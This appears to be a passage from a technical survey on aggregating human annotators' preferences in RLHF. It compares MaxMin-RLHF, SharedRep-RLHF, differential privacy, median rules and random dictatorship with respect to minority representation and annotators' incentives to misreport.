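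A group can also be poorly served when it is as large as the others. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred short responses, another detailed ones and the third technical ones. A single reward model trained on their pooled comparisons predicted the best-served group's choices 56.2% of the time. It predicted the other two groups' choices only 41.2% and 40.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

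Gopinadh and colleagues then sorted the raters into three clusters, based on the length and content of the responses they had preferred, and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose to between 63.5% and 73.1%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6. Each model had less data, but the preferences in it conflicted less. These figures are rough because there were only 971 comparisons and a quarter of the raters were held back for testing.

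Some methods go further and treat dissent as a kind of error. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) uses annotators' confidence and their agreement with one another to identify minority labels in training data for image generators. It then reduces the effect of those labels so that the model learns more from the majority. This may help if most of the unusual labels are mistakes, but it also reduces the influence of annotators who sincerely hold minority preferences.

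### MaxMin-RLHF and very small groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tries to protect minorities by training for the group that is worst off. It starts with a guess at how the annotators divide into groups and fits a reward model to each group. It then moves every annotator to the group whose model best explains their choices, fits the models again, and repeats. In one experiment, this placed every simulated annotator in the right group after four rounds. Finally, it trains the policy to maximize the lowest group's expected reward while keeping the policy close to the original model.

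This works only if the developer knows what the worst-off group wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated a MaxMin-RLHF experiment on film reviews and found that the minority approached parity with the majority only when it made up about 20% of the data. This is because MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to that group's comparisons alone, and the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The reward model for a group that supplies 1% of the data therefore has about ten times the error of a model trained on all the data.

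SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's comparisons to learn what the groups have in common. It represents a group's reward weights as

θ = B × w

The matrix B describes a small number of traits, such as correctness or brevity, and is the same for all groups. Each group has its own vector w, which measures how much it values each trait. A small group therefore only has to supply enough data to estimate the few numbers in its w. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset, but this looks optimistic for tiny groups, because a group's w can be estimated only from its own comparisons.

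The comparison of the two methods used simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority mainly wanted a positive tone but also some brevity. For school mathematics, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred short ones and the minority preferred detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average satisfaction with the trained model.

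| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Even without privacy, both methods fell well short of training on the groups' true preferences, which gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On the mathematics task, a minority of 15% or more did better with its own model.

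### Separate models under differential privacy

Training a separate model for each group doesn't use up extra ε if every annotator belongs to only one group. However, each model then has less data, which increases its error, and privacy makes the increase larger. By the error formula for AUP-RLHF, a model for 50 of 1,000 annotators has about 4.5 times the ordinary error of a pooled model and 20 times the error added by privacy. The theorem behind the formula requires far more than 50 people, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

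Andrey and colleagues observed the same tradeoff when they built a separate model of each group's census records. The table shows the error of the AIM method.

| Privacy | White men, one model | White men, separate models | Black men, one model | Black men, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| ε = 10 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| ε = 1 | 2.9% | 2.6% | 8.6% | 8.1% |

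Without privacy, separate models reduced the error for black men by three quarters. At ε = 1, almost all of this benefit disappeared. Andrey and colleagues also trained classifiers on the artificial records to predict income and compared them with classifiers trained on the real ones. At ε = 1, separate models increased the loss of ranking quality from 2.0 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale for black men, and from 1.9 to 2.7 for black women.

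Learning shared traits first, as SharedRep-RLHF does, seems better suited to private training. The ratio of privacy error to ordinary error depends, by the same formula, on the number of weights divided by the number of people, so it is no higher when learning five weights from 50 people than when learning 100 weights from 1,000. The developer would have to divide ε between the shared traits and the group's own weights, because each person's labels affect both, and would also need a private way to form the groups. Nobody appears to have tried this.

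Giving small groups more weight can increase the noise needed for privacy. If five people form the worst-off group under MaxMin-RLHF, each of them can have a large effect on the policy, and the developer must add enough noise to hide it. This influence also matters for incentives, because an annotator can gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF, as an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows. *APPA* (2026) argues that attending only to the worst-off group sacrifices too much for everyone else. It instead gives groups more weight when the model has served them badly in the past, but never reduces any group's weight to zero. The group bound still applies, whatever weights are chosen.

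### Representing disagreement without groups

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid dividing people into groups, partly because small groups may lack the data to train a reliable model. They train several reward functions and require that the share of functions preferring a to b match the share of annotators who do. If 30% of annotators prefer b, about 30% of the functions, by weight, should prefer it. The developer trains a policy on each function and can pick a policy at random for each request. If every policy reliably followed its function, users would see b about 30% of the time, compared with 1.4% under the single reward model with β = 5.

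This approach requires only the share of people who chose each response, not their identities. A developer could add noise to those shares before training and then reuse the noisy shares as often as necessary. The noise would be small for pairs that many people had judged, but most RLHF datasets have only a few judgments per pair.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also prove that a developer can drop the functions that disagree most with the population and lose only a limited amount of calibration. They want to exclude views that most annotators would strongly reject. But this again requires telling an extreme view from an unusual but reasonable one, which counting labels cannot do.

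### Changing how gradients are clipped

Zhao, Rehn and colleagues propose fixing adaptive clipping by setting a minimum clipping length. In their example with the two clusters of numbers, the estimate then ends close to 0.4. The software has to count privately how many gradients exceed the current length, but it can add so much noise to this count that the rest of training needs only about 0.5% more noise to compensate.

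They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with about 600 examples of the digit 8 and 6,000 of each other digit, and on images of clothing with equal numbers in each category. The minimum clipping length raised accuracy in the worst-served category by over 10 percentage points compared with ordinary adaptive clipping, and by 5 points compared with a fixed length. Shirts, coats and pullovers were as common as the other clothing, but they are hard to tell apart, and clipping weakens whatever a model finds hard. It could therefore also weaken a common preference that is difficult to infer from the text of a response.

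Other changes to clipping have been less reliable. DPSGD-Global-Adapt scales all gradients down together, which preserves their relative lengths as well as their directions. Demelius and colleagues found that, after tuning, it narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of their six datasets, though it rarely made matters worse.

Neither method requires the developer to know who belongs to a minority, and neither weakens the privacy guarantee, so the limit on what one annotator can gain by lying stays the same. But a longer clipping length restores some influence to surprising labels, whether the annotator really disagrees or is exaggerating.

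Recruiting 500 people from the minority instead of 50 relaxes the group bound from 0.24 to 0.99 at ε = 0.01 and reduces the noise in an estimate of the group's views by a factor of ten. If the developer also trains a separate model for the group or gives it extra weight, annotators gain a reason to lie about their group membership as well as their preferences.

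## Median rules and other ways to limit strategic annotators

Differential privacy limits lying by reducing every annotator's influence. A developer can also combine preferences using a rule that lets annotators gain little by lying, such as a median, which doesn't change when someone whose answer is above it reports an even higher one. Such rules can remove the gain from lying entirely, but they require stronger assumptions about what annotators want and what the model can do.

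### What exact strategyproofness costs

In the example of the annotator who pretended to dislike caution, one lie reduced total welfare by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can eliminate almost all of it. Suppose that, of 101 annotators, 100 care only about brevity, with a weight of 0.01 each, and the last cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Response a has a brevity of 0.9999 and no other features. Response b has a humour of 0.01 and a formality of 0.99995, but nobody cares about formality.

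With honest reports, a wins with a total of 0.9999, against 0.01 for b. If the last annotator claims to care only about formality, with a weight of 1, b appears to be worth 0.99995 and wins. The true total falls to 0.01, all of which goes to the annotator who lied.

This lie works because the method accepts a weight 100 times as large as anyone else's. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would prevent it, but not the lie about caution.

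Kleine Buening and colleagues then show that, with n annotators, every strategyproof method sometimes falls short of the best possible welfare by a fraction of at least (n − 1)/n. With 1,000 annotators, such a method may achieve only a thousandth of the best possible welfare, however many labels each person provides.

The proof turns elections into RLHF problems. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so annotators can rank the responses in any order. A strategyproof training method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule. The random version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed alternatives.

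All of these rules do badly when every annotator has a different favourite, worth 1 to them, but they all share a second choice worth 0.999 and value everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of nearly n, but a dictator picks their own favourite, with a total value of about 1. A rule limited to two alternatives does no better, because with enough possible responses it will almost never include the one that happens to be everybody's second choice.

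### Why the theorem doesn't rule out private methods

The exponential mechanism handles this example well. With 1,000 annotators, ε = 0.1 and total utility as the quality score, the shared second choice gets a weight of about e^50, compared with about 1 for every other response. It would almost certainly be chosen even if there were a million other responses, and no annotator could gain more than 0.05 by lying.

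*Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) shows how small the permitted gain from lying can be before the impossibility returns. Suppose n people vote on three alternatives and nobody can gain more than γ by lying. If γ is below 1/(27n), the only possible rules are the lotteries in Gibbard's theorem. Once γ is well above 12/n, every ordinary voting rule has a close approximation that is approximately strategyproof.

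Their rule counts how many ballots would have to change for each alternative to win. It then picks an alternative with probability proportional to

1 − (number of ballots) × γ/(12 + 3γ)

or never picks it if this is negative. With 100 million voters and γ = 0.001, the winner is always within 12,500 changed ballots of the true winner. With 1,000 voters and γ = 0.05, it is only within about 243, which is nearly a quarter of the electorate.

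Birrell and Pass prove the impossibility at very small γ with much the same idea as the lottery that Nissim and colleagues proposed to penalise lying. With a small probability, their modified rule draws one voter and picks an alternative from that voter's ranking, favouring those near the top. If γ is tiny, a liar loses more through this lottery than the lie could gain, so the modified rule is exactly strategyproof and Gibbard's theorem applies to it.

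Differential privacy has a similar limit. At ε = 1/n, the group bound implies that replacing all n reports multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e, or about 2.7, so the mechanism hardly responds to its annotators. The theorem of Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore describes what developers lose by removing the last small incentive to lie. Developers who can tolerate a gain of 0.05 from lying can avoid that loss.

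Randomness is essential here. Under a deterministic rule, a successful lie changes the outcome with certainty, and someone with the same ranking might care only about that change. Birrell and Pass note that deterministic rules with a small γ are therefore still dictatorships. A developer who wants a deterministic method has to restrict the problem instead, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do.

### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

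The Pessimistic Median of MLEs method starts from maximum-likelihood estimates (MLEs). As before, an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of d features. Each of the n annotators labels m comparisons.

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's labels by maximum likelihood.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set that contains the annotator's reported weights with high probability. Its size is proportional to about √(d/m), and it extends furthest in the directions that the annotator's comparisons cover worst.
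3. Pick one set of weights from each confidence set and take the median of each feature's weight separately. Repeating this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Judge each policy by the plausible median that gives it the lowest average reward, and choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

The theory assumes that the average features of all possible policies form a hyperrectangle, a box in many dimensions, so the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the feature's median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative.

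Only the sign of each median matters, so if the developer knows everyone's weights exactly, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. The method is then exactly strategyproof, because someone who wants more caution can't get it by claiming to want less, and exaggerating how much they want it doesn't give them a second vote. The method avoids the impossibility theorem because its proof relies on responses that can't be combined, and a box allows every combination.

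Real responses often involve tradeoffs, and then the median is open to manipulation. Suppose the model can only choose between response a, with brevity 1/2 and caution 1/2, and response b, with brevity 3/4 and caution 0. Three annotators have these weights:

| | Brevity | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under the median weights, a is worth 0.45 and b is worth 0.375, so a wins. Annotator 1 slightly prefers b, by 0.75 to 0.70. If this annotator claims not to care about caution, the median weight on caution falls to 0.1, the value of a falls to 0.30, and b wins. If a response with brevity 3/4 and caution 1/2 were also available, it would win whether or not annotator 1 lied.

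### What the incentive bound depends on

With real data, the developer has to estimate the weights from labels, which gives annotators an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose an annotator has a weight of 0.2 on caution and sees 57 pairs that differ by one unit of caution and nothing else. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they have a 55% chance of picking the more cautious response in each pair, so there is a 22% chance that they pick it in fewer than half of the pairs. The method would then count them as wanting less caution. They can avoid this by always picking the more cautious response.

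Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, an annotator can gain at most

K × κ × √((d + ln(n/α))/m)

by lying. K is a constant for a given limit on how large scores can be, but it grows quickly with that limit. κ measures how poorly the annotator's comparisons cover the features of any policy the developer might train. Accuracy bounds usually require good coverage of the best policy only, but a lie might lead to any policy, so the incentive bound requires coverage of all of them. An annotator can't change κ through their labels, because it depends only on which pairs they see.

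The bound is loose for realistic amounts of data. If weights and features both have length at most 1, utilities lie between −1 and 1 and κ is typically around √d, so the bound is d/√m, ignoring constants and logarithms. Differential privacy with ε = 0.1 guarantees a limit of a twentieth of the utility range. To match that, each annotator would have to label about a million comparisons if there are 100 features, or 2,500 if there are five.

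The lies that remain attractive are fairly harmless, however. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategy that is best whatever the other annotators do keeps the sign of every weight and at most exaggerates its size. Exaggeration can't increase the error, because it only reduces the method's uncertainty about the signs of the annotator's weights. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee anything similar about which lies people will tell.

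### What the median costs

The same paper also bounds how far the policy falls short of the best average welfare. If annotators are honest or exaggerate in this way, the shortfall is at most

K × √(d × ln(n/α)/n) + K × n × κ* × √((d + ln(n/α))/m)

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the annotator whose data cover it worst.

The second part implies that recruiting more annotators makes the result worse unless each also provides many more labels. This is probably an artefact of the proof, which replaces the estimates one annotator at a time and adds up the n errors. A median can't move further than the largest error in the numbers it summarises, so the result should worsen much more slowly than the second part implies as annotators are added.

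The first part, by contrast, looks too optimistic. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it from a lemma stating that the median of annotators' weights approaches their mean as the number of annotators grows. This is true only if the median and mean of the whole population are equal, as they are when opinions are spread symmetrically. Otherwise the shortfall may never disappear, and minorities with strong preferences suffer from it.

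For example, suppose four annotators have a weight of −0.1 on caution and a fifth has a weight of 1. The mean is 0.12 and the median is −0.1. If the model's caution can range from −1 to 1, using the mean leads to a caution of 1, which gives the four a utility of −0.1 each and the fifth a utility of 1, for a total of 0.6. Using the median leads to a caution of −1 and a total of −0.6. With 800 annotators of the first kind and 200 of the second, the average loss per person from using the median instead of the mean is the same.

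Taking the median of each feature separately can even produce a result that reflects nobody's preferences. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of three voters with the preferences (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each feature matters to only one voter, so its median is zero. The mean would be 1/3 for every feature. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the voters' preferences, would also be 1/3 for every feature, but according to the paper, the coordinate-wise median is harder to manipulate.

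The mean reflects how strongly annotators feel, but this also lets them gain by exaggerating. If the fifth annotator's true weight on caution were 0.1 and they reported it honestly, the mean would be −0.06. They could raise it to 0.12 by claiming a weight of 1, and so get the more cautious model. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell this annotator from one whose true weight is 1.

### Voting on each prompt

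Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find strategyproof rules that don't need the features to form a box. They assume that the developer already knows each annotator's reported weights, and that the model answers every prompt by choosing between two responses. They summarise a model by its impact, which is the average over all prompts of

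(features of the first response − features of the second) × (probability of choosing the first − 1/2)

A person's utility, measured relative to choosing at random, is the weighted sum of the features in this average. Finding the model with the highest total welfare is therefore a linear problem over the set of possible impacts, even though the model's answers depend on its weights in a complicated way.

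In voting by issues, one of the rules they study, each annotator's weights determine a vote on every prompt. A separate rule for each prompt turns the votes on it into a probability of giving the first response. This can be any rule, such as majority rule, under which an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely and a unanimous vote always wins. An annotator's utility is a sum with one term per prompt, and their vote on a prompt affects only that prompt's term, so voting honestly on every prompt is always best.

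The response to each prompt can be chosen independently, just as each coordinate of the median could be in the box. But a language model can give an enormous number of responses to a prompt. With three or more to choose from, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to each prompt and rules out most of these voting rules.

### Random dictatorship

Another rule in this family is random dictatorship, which draws an annotator at random for each prompt and gives the response that person would prefer. If 5% of annotators prefer b, users see b 5% of the time. Lying can't help an annotator, however many responses there are, because their report matters only when they are drawn, and then an honest report gets them what they want. The developer has to fix each person's chance of being drawn before seeing any reports.

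Running a separate model for every annotator would be expensive, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model, answering at random with suitable probabilities, can give each person the same average utility as the lottery, or come as close as the developer likes. The match holds only on average over all prompts, so a 5% minority won't necessarily get its preferred response 5% of the time on the prompts it cares about.

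Random dictatorship loses some welfare whenever people disagree. If 70 of 100 people prefer a, and everyone's preference is equally strong, always giving a satisfies 70 people. Random dictatorship satisfies 58 on average, because 30% of the time it gives the response that only 30 people want. In the worst case, it achieves almost none of the possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss relative to the model that maximises total utility, using four sets of real choices.

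| Choices about | Comparisons per annotator | Held-out choices the fitted weights predict | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 480 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 57 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Who should get donated food | 45 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 69 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss was smallest where people agreed most. The majority's average lead was 66 percentage points in the kidney data and 41 in the choices about cars.

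The third column shows why exact strategyproofness is hard to achieve in practice. If the fitted weights misjudge a quarter of an annotator's choices between chatbot responses, the annotator doesn't always get what they want when the lottery picks them. They may then do better by labelling as if their preferences were firmer, as they could under the median.

Ordinary RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the training prompts resemble those in use, a model fitted to pooled labels has the same average impact as answering each prompt with the choice of a randomly drawn annotator. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, and each person's share of the labels is the same on every prompt, this is exactly random dictatorship, so pooled RLHF is strategyproof. If annotators sometimes choose the response they like less, as the Bradley-Terry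 formula assumes, they can gain by exaggerating. For example, someone who would honestly pick their preferred response 73% of the time does better by picking it every time.

This is compatible with the finding that pooled labels work like a Borda count, which voters can manipulate, because the two results assume that the system uses the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply, which corresponds to β = 1. With strong training, the system almost always chooses the response with the highest score, and annotators can again gain by ranking a strong rival last.

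### Comparison with differential privacy

| | Annotator-level differential privacy | Pessimistic Median | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the incentive guarantee depends on | ε, δ and the range of utilities | Independent features and accurate estimates of each person's weights | Knowing which response each person prefers |
| Is the truth strictly better than a lie? | Not in general | Only when a person's vote decides a feature | Yes, by a margin proportional to 1/n |
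| Coalitions | Possible gain rises gradually with size | No effect on clear majorities, but a few people can decide a close vote | Influence equals the group's share of annotators |
| Labels needed per annotator | One is enough | Enough to estimate every weight | Enough to predict the person's choices |
| Minorities | Influence limited by the number of people, and weakened further by noise and clipping | No influence on a feature if a majority wants the opposite | Influence proportional to size |

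Differential privacy's guarantee is the most dependable because it holds whatever annotators want. The median's guarantee fails if the features aren't independent, and both the median and random dictatorship depend on estimating people's preferences correctly. Differential privacy also handles small contributions from many people better than the other methods do. But Halpern and colleagues explain that one label per person isn't enough to distinguish a population in which everybody is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions.

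Of the three, only random dictatorship always penalises a lie that changes which response the person appears to prefer, but the penalty is small. If there are 1,000 annotators and the best possible model is worth $200 more to someone than the worst, lying about everything costs that person at most 20 cents. Payments can reward honesty more strongly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes charges modelled on auctions and payments for answers that fit other people's, while *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give honest workers more influence or more pay over many rounds.

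The median resists some coalitions completely. If 600 annotators want more of a feature and 300 want less, another 100 can't change the result whatever they report. But even when nobody can manipulate the median alone, two people can gain by trading votes across features. Suppose each of three annotators has a weight of 5 on their own favourite feature and −1 on the other two. Every median is −1, so the policy sets all three features to −1 and everyone gets −5 + 1 + 1 = −3. If annotators 1 and 2 agree to support each other's favourites, those two features rise to 1. Annotators 1 and 2 then each get 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and annotator 3 falls to −7.

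Under random dictatorship, ten people out of 1,000 can change the probability of any response by at most 0.01, compared with 0.05 under differential privacy at ε = 0.01. However, each extra account gives its owner another chance of being picked, so someone with 100 of 1,000 accounts decides a tenth of all answers.

Letting one randomly drawn annotator determine the whole model also satisfies the relaxed definition of differential privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, but few developers would accept a model that depends entirely on one person's tastes. Drawing a new annotator for each prompt avoids that risk, but few developers would accept this either, because a lone annotator among a thousand who wants the model to help with crimes would get their way in a thousandth of the relevant answers.

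A developer could combine the median with privacy by holding a noisy majority vote on each feature, like the two-candidate election that Chen and colleagues designed. If the features are independent and the developer knows which way each person wants them to move, honesty is exactly optimal. It is also strictly better than lying about any feature a person cares about, because the random noise gives every vote some chance of deciding the result. The group bound limits what people can gain by trading votes.

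The accuracy lost to noise depends mainly on the number of features. If the privacy losses for each feature simply add up, a total ε of 0.1 across 100 features leaves 0.001 for each, and the noise this requires often overturns a lead of several hundred votes. Most results would be close to random with 1,000 annotators, but the noise would rarely matter with 100,000. A minority with strong preferences would still lose on every feature where a clear majority mildly disagreed.
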